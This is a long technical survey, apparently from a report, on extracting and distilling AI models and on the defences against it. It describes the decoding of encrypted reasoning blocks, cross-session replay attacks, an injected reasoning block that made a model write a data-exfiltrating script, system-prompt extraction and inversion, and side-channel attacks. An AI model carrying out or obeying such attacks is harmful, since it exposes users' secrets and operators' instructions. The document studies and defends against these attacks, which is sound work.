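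This rules out summaries, which would be much shorter, but it doesn't show that the wording is correct. A second experiment provides stronger evidence. Panfilov and colleagues decoded blocks from other people's conversations, and of the 704 private items they recovered from genuine users' sessions, such as names, addresses and passwords, 640 also appeared in the visible conversation. A decoder working only from the encrypted block could hardly have guessed them. The recovered text is therefore probably close to the original, though the researchers say they cannot verify every token.

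### Private data in published logs

Those conversations were public because developers often share logs of their sessions with AI agents, either so that others can reproduce the work or because they left the logs in a code repository. The researchers collected 6,708 such sessions from GitHub and Hugging Face and decoded the 315,320 reasoning blocks in them. They recovered 367 items of personal information and 182 credentials. Some came from benchmark tests with invented people, but the sessions of real users alone contained 62 API keys, 33 passwords, 24 access tokens and 7 private keys. Only 0.3% of the blocks contained anything private, but because a session has many blocks, 4.9% of sessions leaked at least one real item.

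Removing secrets before publication did not necessarily make users safer. When a user asks an agent to remove the secrets from a project, the model may list them in its hidden reasoning to keep track of what to delete. The user then publishes the cleaned project along with an encrypted copy of that reasoning, which still contains the secrets. Only the provider was supposed to be able to read the copy, so the user could not check it. In real users' sessions, 64 of the recovered items did not appear in the visible conversation. Users may have deleted some of them from the text but not from the encrypted reasoning, and the model may have drawn others from its stored memory of the user. A few could be decoding errors, since there was nothing to check them against.

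Attackers could also use the flaw to insert text. Panfilov and colleagues had one model write reasoning that accepted a malicious instruction, then placed the block containing it in another conversation. GPT-5.6 Sol treated the block as its own earlier thinking. When asked for a script to add a slide to a presentation, the model wrote one that also uploaded the file to an outside server. The tag was valid, and a filter that reads only the visible conversation could not have found the instruction.

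### Tying each block to its conversation

The main repair that Panfilov and colleagues propose is to include the missing context in the tag:

tag = MAC(key, header, encrypted reasoning, account, conversation so far)

If an attacker moves a block to another account or puts it after different messages, the recomputed tag no longer matches. A provider can also refuse to let one model read another's blocks, as Anthropic seems to have done for Fable 5. Both measures interfere with legitimate uses. Customers switch models mid-conversation, and software shortens long conversations to make them fit, a step called compaction. With strict binding, either change could make the earlier reasoning unusable. *Stealing OpenAI Reasoning Traces via Compaction Smuggling* (Becker, 2026) also reported a way to extract OpenAI's reasoning through compaction.

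A provider could instead keep the reasoning on its own servers and give the customer a random reference number, which contains nothing to decrypt. This requires storage and makes the service more complicated. A third option is to delete the reasoning after each answer, so the model has to work without it in later turns.

None of these changes stops a customer from asking a model about the reasoning in its current context, because whichever model continues the conversation needs the decrypted text. Panfilov and colleagues conclude that encrypted reasoning blocks can "never be more than semi-hidden" unless the model itself resists every attempt to extract them.

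Green reported that, after the first warning, the three providers did not acknowledge any security implications in May. All three acknowledged the report that Panfilov and colleagues later sent them with a working attack, and by August the attack no longer worked. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company had "begun building short-term mitigations", according to The Indian Express' *Can an AI model's 'reasoning' be extracted?*. OpenAI later confirmed that the attack paths were real.

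The decoded text also revealed details that customers can't see in the summaries. On one contest problem, the summary of Opus 4.8's reasoning described an orderly derivation, but the recovered text showed that the model began by recognising the problem and stating the answer from memory. Some of GPT-5's reasoning was barely legible. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that providers could eventually stop encrypting the reasoning of older models, so that many more people could check how they work. This would reveal little of commercial value once a model is well behind the best, though any dangerous information in the reasoning would still pose a risk.

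### The campaigns of 2026

On 30 September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* reported that outsiders had tried the same kind of attack on a large scale. Activity started low on 1 July and peaked on 24 and 25 July, when more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests that followed one extraction pattern, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* reports that OpenAI later found more than 15,000 users with similar prompts. OpenAI says it had stopped the campaign by 28 July. In one method, the operators moved encrypted reasoning into a new conversation and asked a model there to reveal it. OpenAI says the operators did not break its encryption or reach any stored conversations.

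OpenAI attributes the core of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot AI but is not sure that all the users belonged to one group. It has not said how many attempts succeeded. Even if only a modest share of the 16,000 did, the results could have been useful, given what the s1 group achieved with a thousand samples. But most of this activity cannot have contributed to the first release of Moonshot's Kimi K3, which came out on 16 July, eight days before the activity peaked. Moonshot had denied in July that it made K3 by distillation.

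Anthropic had made broader accusations three weeks earlier in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers abuse of Claude between December 2025 and August 2026 and names seven Chinese laboratories in its section on distillation. unwire.hk's *Anthropic 揭 7 大 Claude 濫用類別 由網絡攻擊到導彈研發* (2026) gives figures for five of them.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | What Anthropic says the company did |
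|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | Added a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July | Passed its own customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as Kimi's |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Passed on requests from users of coding tools |
| Z.ai | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | Targeted Fable's cyber abilities, then switched to Opus 4.6 |
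| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | Collected exchanges for distillation |

These counts cover all exchanges and do not measure how much hidden reasoning each company obtained. Alibaba's alleged method did not involve encrypted blocks, so binding them would not have prevented it. The method may also not have captured the hidden reasoning, since a model told to explain itself in its answer can write something different from what it wrote beforehand. Moonshot allegedly saved Claude's encrypted blocks and had Claude turn them back into readable reasoning in new sessions. Anthropic calls these "cross-session replay attacks", and they closely match what Panfilov and colleagues did.

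CNA's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that passing on live requests also exposed Moonshot's and DeepSeek's customers, whose conversations sometimes contained sensitive information. According to unwire.hk, the exposed material included working login credentials for an organisation connected to the Russian defence ministry. Alibaba did not immediately respond to CNA's request for comment. As with the February accusations, Anthropic holds the account records behind the attributions.

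Panfilov and colleagues provide some evidence from outside the companies. They gave open-weight models 90 questions and the first few words of a proprietary model's reasoning, then let them continue it. For certain prompts, Kimi K3 continued in a way strikingly similar to Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither Inkling, an American model from Thinking Machines, nor a DeepSeek model showed this similarity to Opus. Ordinary web text explains this result less well than it explains K3's habit of calling itself Claude, because few web pages contain a model's private reasoning. But providers used to return reasoning in readable form, and a developer could have trained on old collections of it. The researchers say their work "cannot causally establish distillation".

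Stolen reasoning might give a provider a better legal claim than copied answers. LawAI, a legal research organisation, doubts that ordinary outputs qualify as trade secrets but says full, nonpublic chains of reasoning would be a different case. Trade secret law requires reasonable efforts to keep the information secret. Encryption would help a provider show that it had made such efforts, but a replay flaw it had known about for months might count against it.

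### How well the new defences work

On 12 October, Anthropic said that distillers were extracting "10 to 100 times" fewer reasoning tokens than before its latest safeguards, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. The company put the false alarm rate below 0.1%. It estimated the reduction itself and can count only the extraction it detects.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports how often attacks succeeded in an internal test. It was published on 20 November, three days after OpenAI introduced GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. The test used automated attackers, built on six different models, that had access only to the target's outputs and adjusted their approach in response. Some attacks tried to extract reasoning from an earlier request, as in the replay attacks, while others targeted the reasoning the model was producing for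 the current request. The last two columns below apply the reported rates to a campaign of 16,000 attempts, the size of the July peak.

| Target | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra | Successes in 16,000 attempts, before | Successes in 16,000 attempts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier reasoning | 54.0% | 0.2% | 8,640 | 32 |
| Current reasoning | 22.9% | 0.9% | 3,664 | 144 |

The improvement is larger for earlier reasoning, as one would expect from a change to the blocks. Earlier reasoning used to be easier to extract than current reasoning and is now harder. GPT-6.2 ties its reasoning to the conversation that produced it, much as Panfilov and colleagues had proposed. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展*, if a customer edits an earlier message, the interface discards the reasoning that came after it, and older models with weaker safeguards cannot read the new models'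 blocks. These changes don't protect current reasoning, because the model already has that text. To protect it, OpenAI trains the model to refuse and uses classifiers to check requests and outputs.

At a success rate of 0.9%, an attacker would need about 111,000 attempts to collect a thousand samples. A large company could afford that, but would find it difficult to hide from a provider that looks for such attempts. The rates are averages over the six attackers, so the best attacker probably did better. They also come from OpenAI's attacks on its own product, and outsiders may find methods that its testers did not try. An earlier fix did not fully protect GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September. OpenAI had already blocked the attack that Panfilov and colleagues reported, but its attackers still recovered earlier reasoning more than half the time under the model's original safeguards.

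The defences also have to cover every place where the model runs. In September, OpenAI still had to bring the versions hosted by partner companies up to its own standard and wanted more checks on what models pass to outside tools, according to Tom's Hardware.

### How much exact reasoning helps a student

OpenAI also tested whether protecting the exact text makes much difference, since customers see summaries anyway. It trained two copies of the same student model on a teacher model's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One copy received the teacher's exact reasoning, while the other received only the answers, summaries and record of tool use that an ordinary customer sees.

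After this first stage, called supervised fine-tuning, the student trained on exact reasoning usually did better. OpenAI then trained both students further with reinforcement learning. OKDIARIO reports that the student trained on exact reasoning was then ahead only with the largest amount of computing tested per answer, and that the student trained on summaries did better with less. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* mentions only that the advantage persisted with larger amounts of computing, which makes the result sound more favourable to OpenAI than it was.

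OpenAI concludes that protecting the reasoning can limit the transfer of cyberattack skills. This is a reasonable conclusion for an attacker who stops after the first stage, or who can run long computations for each answer. Such computations may matter most for difficult attacks. But a developer that can run reinforcement learning, as all the accused laboratories can, could get most of the benefit from summaries. The result fits the experiment with GPT-5.4 mini, where a student model benefited from reasoning that another model had made up.

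### Recovering a system prompt

An operator is a company that writes a system prompt for a model. In the prompt, it might instruct the model to act as a shop's assistant, set out the shop's return policy and forbid the model to discuss competitors. Operators often want to hide their prompts from rivals, or from users who might look for gaps in the rules. Users have tried to extract system prompts by asking the model to repeat them. LawAI notes that mass distillers have also been accused of using prompts that draw out hidden instructions.

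A tester who knows the real prompt can measure an attack's success by comparing the recovered prompt with it. The strictest measure is exact recovery, which requires a perfect copy. A looser one is the share of the prompt's words recovered in the right order. Suppose the prompt is "You are a booking assistant. Never offer refunds above 50 euros." One attacker recovers it with "over" in place of "above", and another with "500" in place of "50". Both fail the exact test and get 10 of the 11 words right, but only the first has learned the refund limit. Comparing meaning would distinguish them better, provided the comparison is sensitive to numbers. A real attacker has no original to compare with. Repeating the attack helps, because invented prompts tend to vary between attempts, but a model can also repeat the same mistake.

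Attackers can also infer a hidden prompt from a model's outputs without getting the model to repeat it, a technique called language model inversion. A system prompt changes the probability of every next token, including tokens that never appear in an answer. If the shop's assistant would normally mention a certain competitor with probability 0.2, but the interface shows a probability of 0.0001, the prompt probably contains an instruction to avoid mentioning it.

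*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) introduced a method called PILS, which uses the probabilities from many steps of an answer. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, 16 steps give 512,000 numbers, far too many to feed conveniently into another model. PILS can compress them because the logits are all computed from a much shorter hidden state, the same property that exposed the last layer of OpenAI's models. If the hidden dimension is 4,096, the 16 steps shrink to 65,536 numbers with no loss of information. A trained model, the inverter, then converts these numbers into a guess at the prompt.

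PILS recovered the exact prompt 2 to 3.5 times as often as the best earlier methods, and on one test set the rate rose from 17% to 60%. Longer answers reveal more about the prompt: recovery was 5% to 27% higher when an inverter trained on 16 steps received 32. The method also performed well on system prompts, which are harder to recover. An interface that returns no probabilities blocks this form of the attack, but customers can sometimes reconstruct probabilities from other controls, as the attacks on OpenAI's last layer showed. Users can also still ask the model for its prompt directly.

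System prompts pass one of the two tests that Carlini, Athalye and their co-authors set for a secret and fail the other. An operator can replace a prompt in minutes, but users can extract information about it with queries, and it can't be withheld from the model that has to follow it. Operators should therefore write the prompt as if users will see it, and keep passwords, keys and other customers' data out of it. They should also enforce important rules outside the prompt. For example, the payment software should check each refund against the shop's limit, so that a user who has read the prompt, or got the model to ignore it, still can't get more than 50 euros.

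## Detecting, degrading and marking outputs

A provider that sells a model's answers has to keep giving them, even though some customers may be collecting them to train a rival model. It can try to detect those customers, make its answers less useful for training, or mark the answers to recognise a copy later.

### Spotting an artificial customer

Juuti, Szyller and colleagues described an early detector for image classifiers in *PRADA* (2019). For each new query, it measures the distance to the nearest earlier query from the same customer that the model put in the same category. An ordinary customer's distances roughly follow a bell curve, but attackers at the time often made new queries by moving old ones a fixed step, so their distances bunched together. PRADA applies a standard statistical test for a bell curve and raises an alarm when a customer's distances fail it.

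In the hospital's case, the records of a clinic's real patients differ by varying amounts. A rival who sends one record, then the same record with blood glucose one unit higher, then with blood pressure one unit higher, repeatedly produces a distance of exactly one. PRADA caught every extraction attack known at the time, with no false alarms, in its developers' tests. But an attacker can add harmless queries to fill out the curve of distances, or use real inputs from the start, as *Knockoff Nets* did with ordinary photographs.

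Such a test also needs dozens of queries from one customer before it can give a result. At the July peak of the campaign against OpenAI, the 16,000 requests averaged about four per user. Tom's Hardware, citing Anthropic's September report, says Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in ten days, or fewer than six per account per day. A limit low enough to stop this would also stop nearly every paying customer.

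### Counting across accounts

Providers therefore look for groups of accounts that behave alike. Anthropic found that the accounts alleged to be DeepSeek's had identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. It runs classifiers on its traffic to find these signs and near-identical prompts like those it reported in February. It has also tightened verification for educational, security research and startup accounts, which fraudsters exploited most often.

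The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and for individual subscriptions with as much traffic as a whole company. After the July campaign, OpenAI tightened its signup controls and expanded monitoring of related networks, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. Companies also exchange what they find, because a distiller blocked by one provider can move to another. Built In's *America's Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share information on distillation, and OpenAI passed its July findings to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

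OpenAI takes action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, OKDIARIO reports. It removes whole networks at once, and the rate rose sharply in summer 2026, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026). These counts measure effort better than success because they do not show how much the operators had already collected, and Anthropic says proxy networks replace banned accounts with new ones. A ban hurts an operator only if a new account costs more than the value of the answers it can collect before the provider finds it.

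In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) still consider detection across many queries the most promising direction. They argue that a provider often can't tell the purpose of a single request, since a mathematician and a distiller may ask for the same proof. Based on the published reports, they think current systems probably recognise distillation campaigns only in hindsight, rather than stopping them in real time.

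### A theoretical limit on watching queries

Better statistics may not rescue a detector that sees only queries. Ari Karchmer studied this problem in *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2022). An observational defence examines a client's queries and decides whether to keep serving that client. Karchmer calls it complete if it lets honest clients through, and sound if it catches attackers before they can reconstruct the model. He proved that no efficient defence can be both when a decision tree of moderate size can compute the model, provided that a common cryptographic assumption holds. (A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of simple questions about the input.)

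The assumption concerns a puzzle called learning parity with noise. Suppose the secret is the string 1011 and someone draws the random string 1101. Both have a 1 in two positions, the first and fourth, and two is even, so the parity bit is 0. The person repeats this with many random strings and publishes each string with its parity bit, but occasionally flips the bit. Anyone could find the secret by solving linear equations if no bits were flipped, but no known method finds a long secret quickly when some are, and the published strings and bits look random.

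An attacker can build queries out of such strings. No fast test can distinguish these queries from an honest client's random ones without solving the puzzle, but the attacker knows the secret and can use the hidden structure to learn the model from the answers. This cryptographic technique, called covert learning, comes from earlier work by Canetti and Karchmer.

The theorem is narrower than its conclusion might suggest. The main attack imitates clients who send uniformly random inputs, but patients' measurements are correlated. Karchmer's extension to other distributions covers only simpler models. The theorem also does not apply to defences that alter the answers or check who is paying for the account. It rules out a general guarantee from watching queries alone, but a detector can still catch careless attackers and make careful ones work harder.

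### Rounding and withholding

The simplest way to degrade an answer is to return fewer digits. In the two-input example from the equation-solving attack, the service returned 0.3775 and 0.8176, from which the attacker computed a weight of 2. If the service rounds these to 0.38 and 0.82, the attacker gets 2.006. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding to four or five decimal places had no effect on their attacks. Rounding to two or three weakened them, but they still did much better than attacks that used only labels. Honest users lose little when answers are rounded to two places, unless they need to tell small risks apart, because 0.1% and 0.4% both become zero.

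Withholding probabilities altogether deprives honest users of more information but barely slows a distiller. The clinic would learn that "neither" is the most likely outcome for a patient, but not that her risk of cancer is 17.5%. When Krishna, Tomar and colleagues repeated some of their attacks on BERT-based classifiers using only labels, the students' accuracy fell only slightly. Chatbot distillers already work from text without probabilities.

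### Answers designed to mislead a student

Providers can also falsify the probabilities. Adding fresh random noise to every answer is a weak defense, because an attacker can send the same query 100 times and average the replies, which cuts the error tenfold. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz proposed a more targeted method in *Prediction Poisoning* (2019). The service alters the probabilities, within a fixed limit, so that training on them pushes the copied model's weights in a direction as far as possible from the one the true answer would produce. This multiplied the copy's error rate by up to 85, and the researchers reported minimal impact on honest users.

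"Minimal" depends on what users do with the answer. Someone sorting photographs may need only the top category, but a doctor needs the probabilities. If the service promises never to change the top category, someone copying the model can discard the probabilities and train on the unaltered labels.

Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, extended the idea to the worked solutions of reasoning models. The teacher still picks each token at random, but with altered odds:

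score = (log p)/τ + λΔ

Here p is the teacher's probability for the token, τ is the temperature, Δ estimates how much the token would harm a student trained on it, and λ sets how much weight that harm gets. Softmax turns the scores back into probabilities.

The provider doesn't have the copier's student, so it estimates Δ with a small model of its own, the proxy. It computes which change to the proxy's weights would most quickly worsen its results on, say, a mathematics test, and saves a second copy with the weights moved a tiny step in that direction. For each possible next token, the estimate is the log-probability under the worsened copy minus the log-probability under the original, divided by the size of the step. Training on a token that is more likely under the worsened copy would pull a student towards the same bad weights. The method needs only two extra runs of a small model per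 token.

Suppose the teacher is choosing between two sensible words and a nonsensical one, with τ = 1.

| Token | Teacher's probability | λΔ | New probability | New probability with λ three times as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "so" | 60.0% | −0.5 | 35.4% | 5.8% |
| "then" | 39.9% | 0.5 | 63.9% | 76.9% |
| "fiber" | 0.1% | 2 | 0.7% | 17.3% |

A small λ mostly changes the choice between sensible words, while a large one lets nonsense through. This also happened in the paper's experiments. In one example, with the teacher at 82% accuracy, the reasoning reads normally apart from a few oddities. In another, at about 71%, the teacher repeats "fiber" several times and writes that its job is to provide XML-RPC requests, then solves the problem correctly.

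Savani and colleagues could lower a student's accuracy below its level before distillation while the teacher still scored 70%. When they raised the temperature to get the same effect, the teacher's accuracy fell to 20%. The proxy and the student came from different model families, so the provider doesn't need to guess the student's design. But accuracy doesn't measure all the harm to honest users, who may also want to read the reasoning. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) describes cases where the final answer stays correct but the reasoning mixes languages or contains meaningless tokens. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) found loops of repeated tokens, and reports that a rival method, DOGe, makes the teacher change topic abruptly. The paper proposes a variant that poisons the most influential steps and keeps the text coherent.

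### What happens when the student keeps training

All these results describe the student immediately after distillation, but a serious competitor would then train it with reinforcement learning. Javaheri and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling at three strengths on a student with 0.5 billion parameters.

| Strength of poisoning | Loss in the teacher's accuracy, relative | Student after distillation | Student after reinforcement learning |
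|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | Worse than an unpoisoned student | Almost the same as an unpoisoned student |
| Mild | 30% | Worse | Almost the same |
| High | 86% | Worse | Still worse |

Students trained on data with low or mild poisoning also outperformed one trained only with reinforcement learning, so the poisoned data was still worth collecting. Only the strongest setting did lasting damage, which the researchers attributed to the student having a very bad teacher. They think even a 10% loss would be too much for a commercial service.

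In their explanation, distillation widens the range of problems that a student can solve at least once in many attempts, and reinforcement learning then makes the successful attempts more frequent. A poisoned solution can make the student less reliable but still show it an approach worth trying, and later training restores the reliability.

The experiment used small models and only mathematics, where software can check answers for reinforcement learning. A poisoned student might recover less well in fields without such checks. Still, *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Haghifam and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar finding: students that adapt to a defence recover substantially more ability than the usual tests suggest. Antidistillation sampling now looks like only a way to waste some of a copier's time, and it also degrades the answers that honest customers receive.

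### Worse answers for suspects only

A provider could avoid that drawback by degrading only some customers' answers. The September advisory recommends this, advising companies to "subtly alter responses". If honest customers never receive the altered answers, the provider can use poisoning strong enough to survive reinforcement learning.

Altered answers must be subtle enough to escape detection but still harm the model trained on them. According to the same advisory, Chinese companies test the quality of the answers they collect in order to detect countermeasures. A teacher that loses 86% of its accuracy would fail such a test, and the distiller would switch accounts. Weaker poisoning might pass, but Javaheri and colleagues found that its effect disappears. Altered answers probably work best where a distiller can't check them easily, such as in long research summaries. Elsewhere, they at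 least force the distiller to spend effort on checking.

False positives are the larger problem. Suppose a service has ten million accounts and 5,000 of them belong to distillers. A detector that catches 90% of the distillers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would flag 4,500 distillers and about 10,000 innocent customers, who would make up more than two thirds of the people receiving altered answers.

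Bans have the same problem, but a banned customer at least knows about the ban. In November 2026, Chinese users complained of a wave of ChatGPT bans, and 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026) relayed unconfirmed reports that these included people who used their accounts only for themselves. OpenAI had not explained the bans by then. In an earlier case unrelated to distillation, it banned a security researcher for reverse engineering, then apologised and restored the account after 11 days. A customer who silently receives worse answers doesn't know to appeal, and may put faulty code into a product or act on a wrong medical estimate. A provider that cares about honest customers would do better to refuse or slow down suspicious requests openly, even though distillers would then know they had been detected.

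### Watermarks that a student inherits

A provider can also hide a statistical pattern in its answers while keeping them useful. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping et al., 2023) describes the best-known method. Before each token, the service uses a secret key and the preceding token to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. It then adds a small bonus to the logits of the green tokens. Readers rarely notice the pattern, but anyone with the key can recreate the lists and count the green tokens to detect it.

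If half the vocabulary is green for each token, 200 tokens of unmarked text should contain about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of 7.1. A count of 130 is 4.2 standard deviations above that, and would happen by chance in about one in 90,000 unmarked texts. If paraphrasing brings the count down to 110, which about one in 13 unmarked texts would reach by chance, the evidence is too weak to show that the text was marked. The same proportion of green tokens is stronger evidence in a longer text, since 1,100 out of 2,000 is 4.5 standard deviations above the average.

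A student trained on marked text picks up a slight preference for the same green tokens. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues showed in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) that an owner can detect this preference. With access to the student's weights, they detected it even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked, with a result that would arise by chance less than once in 100,000 tests.

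A copier who expects a watermark can remove it. In *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025), Pan, Liu and colleagues tested two methods that each eliminated the pattern a student model had inherited or would have inherited. One paraphrased the training text to target the watermark, and the other corrected the student's word choices after training. The second method preserved what the student had learned.

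A court would need to know that the owner fixed the key before seeing the student model. An owner who could try a million keys afterwards would expect about eleven to give a one in 90,000 result by luck. The owner can remove this doubt by depositing a dated copy of the key with a third party. Still, a match shows only that the student learned from the teacher's text. The developer may have collected that text from public web pages, as Moonshot may have done with Claude's outputs.

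### Planted answers and dataset inference

A fingerprint can tie a copy to a particular customer. In *DAWN* (2019), Szyller, Atli and colleagues had a classifier deliberately give wrong answers to fewer than 0.5% of queries and keep a record of those answers. A model trained on them learns the same mistakes, which an independent model would be very unlikely to share. The owner can then show a judge the matching mistakes and the account that received them. The classifier's accuracy fell by between 0.03% and 0.5%. This loss is negligible for sorting photographs, but at the upper end a hospital would deliberately give one patient in 200 a false result. A copier can weaken the evidence by checking answers against a second model and discarding those that disagree.

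Other fingerprints are secret prompts that the owner trains its model to answer in an unusual way. They are better for identifying a stolen weight file than a distilled copy, because someone who distills the model without sending the secret prompts may never copy the responses.

Dataset inference lets an owner check whether a model was stolen without changing the original model or its answers. Maini, Yaghini and Papernot reasoned in *Dataset Inference* (2021) that any copy of a model inherits something from the original's training data. A classifier tends to place its training examples further from the decision boundary than similar examples it was not trained on. The owner measures these distances in the suspect model for some of the original's private training records and for comparable outside records, then tests whether the averages differ. The difference for one record is too small to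 mean much, but on standard image collections 50 records were enough to claim theft with more than 99% confidence.

The hospital could use this test if a rival's classifier responded to the hospital's patient data as if it had been trained on it. However, *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference* (Szyller, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) shows that the test can falsely implicate a developer whose separate data came from the same distribution, such as another hospital with similar patients. A thief can also evade the test by training the copy on adversarial examples, which changes the distances to the boundary but makes the copy somewhat less accurate. Dataset inference is therefore weakest in disputes between close competitors, where an owner would most want to use it.

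### A signature in the shape of the logits

Language models also carry a mark that nobody added deliberately. Just before the last layer, nearly all of them rescale the hidden state to a fixed length, which places it on a sphere in h dimensions. The matrix W then stretches and rotates the sphere, so the logits always lie on a high-dimensional ellipse. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2026) proposes using this ellipse to identify the model behind an answer.

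In two dimensions, suppose model A stretches a circle of radius 1 by a factor of 3 along the x-axis and leaves the y-axis unchanged. Its outputs (x, y) all satisfy x²/9 + y² = 1. The output (1.8, 0.8) fits, since 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. If model B stretches by a factor of 2 instead, the same output gives 0.81 + 0.64 = 1.45, so B did not produce it. For a real model, the check needs only one full list of log-probabilities. In tests on open models, outputs were several orders of magnitude closer to their own model's ellipse than to any other, even when the alternative was an earlier version of the same model.

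A forger needs about h answers, where h is the model's width, to learn the plane that Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered from OpenAI's logits. Learning an ellipse takes about h²/2 answers, and the time needed to fit it grows with the sixth power of h, so doubling the width multiplies that time by 64.

| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of the queries | Time to fit the ellipse |
|---|---|---|---|
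| babbage-002 | 1,536 | about $1,000 | 4 years |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | at most about 4,650 | about $150,000 | not given |
| Llama 3 70B | 8,192 | over $16 million (hypothetical) | about 16,000 years |

The forging times are extrapolated from tests on a 64-processor machine with ellipses of at most 256 dimensions, and Finlayson and colleagues warn against taking them literally. They also can't rule out a faster way to forge. The time needed to forge grows only polynomially, so the protection is far weaker than that of a real cryptographic signature.

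The ellipse proves where a set of log-probabilities came from. Finlayson and colleagues imagine a provider that denies having produced a harmful answer. If the provider had deposited its ellipse with a third party, that party could check the claim. The third party must be trustworthy, because anyone who knows the ellipse can invent outputs that lie on it. A forger without the ellipse could still reorder genuine saved outputs, but a checker might notice because the log-probabilities contain information about the preceding text.

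The ellipse is little help in detecting unauthorised distillation, because a student model has its own last layer and therefore its own ellipse, however closely it imitates the teacher's text. The ellipse could be used to identify someone who runs a stolen weight file unchanged and returns log-probabilities, but even modest retraining or altered outputs would erase this signature. Most commercial services do not return the log-probabilities needed for the check.

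Even a mark that survives helps only after someone has made the copy. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) describes watermarking as mainly a way to detect copying afterwards, not to interfere with it. An owner with good evidence can ask for damages or an order to withdraw the copied model, if a court has jurisdiction over the company that made it. If that company has already published the weights, people who downloaded them can keep using the copy whatever the court decides.

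## Leaks through hardware, timing and network traffic

The time a processor takes, the power it draws, the memory it reads and the weak radio waves it gives off all vary with the calculation. In the hospital's 243-weight network, the first layer needs 200 multiplications (20 inputs for each of 10 units) and the second needs 30. On a simple chip that multiplies one pair of numbers at a time, the first layer would take almost seven times as long as the second. Someone recording the chip's power use would see a long burst followed by a short one, and could estimate the size of each layer without seeing any of the network's answers.

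*CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU* (2024) dates the first published attacks of this kind to the 1990s, when the targets were devices such as smartcards. A neural network contains far more secret numbers than a smartcard, but it repeats the same calculation for every input, so an attacker can measure it many times.

### From a radio signal to a list of layers

*TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) recovered the architecture of networks running on Google's Edge TPU, a small chip that runs trained models inside devices. Google does not disclose the chip's internal design or clock speed. The researchers removed the cooling fan and heat sink, then moved a probe over the chip in a ten-by-ten grid to find the spot with the strongest signal. It peaked at 500 MHz, which they took to be the clock speed.

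They then recorded the signal while the hidden network processed an input, and compared it with signals from their own networks running on the same board. They considered 5,528 possibilities for each layer. Most were fully connected layers, which link every input to every unit, as in the hospital's network. The rest were pooling layers and two kinds of convolutional layers, which slide small grids of weights (filters) across an image. A program moved each known signal along the recording and computed the correlation at every position. The best match gave the layer's settings and the point where the layer began.

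The second layer's signal also depends on the first layer, because a first layer with 32 filters passes on four times as much data as one with 8. Covering every combination of two layers would take about 31 million recordings. The researchers instead identified the first layer, then recorded 5,528 networks that all began with that layer and differed only in the second. They repeated this for each later layer until no unexplained activity remained in the target's recording. For MobileNet V1, an image classifier, the first match was a convolutional layer with eight filters, each three pixels wide.

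On 18 real image-processing models, the method recovered 99.91% of the settings on average. The errors were small, such as identifying a layer of 965 units as having 963. Each layer took about three hours, so MobileNet V1's 28 layers would take three and a half days, and the largest model's 242 layers about a month.

In calculating the accuracy figure, the researchers assumed that the attacker would correctly guess some of the connections between layers. Some networks combine the output of one layer with that of a much earlier one. The signal shows that the network combines two outputs, but often not which earlier layer supplied the second. The attack also recovers no weights, and the attacker must be able to open the device and run their own models on it. Someone with that much control might be able to copy the model file directly, unless the owner has encrypted it.

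### A neighbour on the same processor

A co-tenant in a cloud data centre cannot attach a probe, but may share a processor's cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data, with the victim. In an attack called Prime+Probe, the co-tenant fills part of the cache with their own data, waits, and times how long the data takes to read again. If the read is slow, another program has pushed the data out. Flush+Reload is more precise but works only if the attacker's and victim's programs use the same copy of some code. The attacker removes a piece of that code from the cache and later times a read of it. A fast read means the victim has used the code since it was removed.

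*Cache Telepathy* (Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas, 2018) used both techniques to infer a network's architecture. Most of a network's running time goes to multiplying matrices, and standard software libraries cut large matrices into blocks of a known size. An attacker who counts the blocks can estimate the matrix's dimensions, which depend on the layer's settings. In a convolutional layer, one dimension equals the number of incoming channels times the square of the filter's width. If this dimension is 576 and the previous layer has 64 filters, which produce 64 channels, the square of the width is 576/64 = 9, so each filter is three pixels wide.

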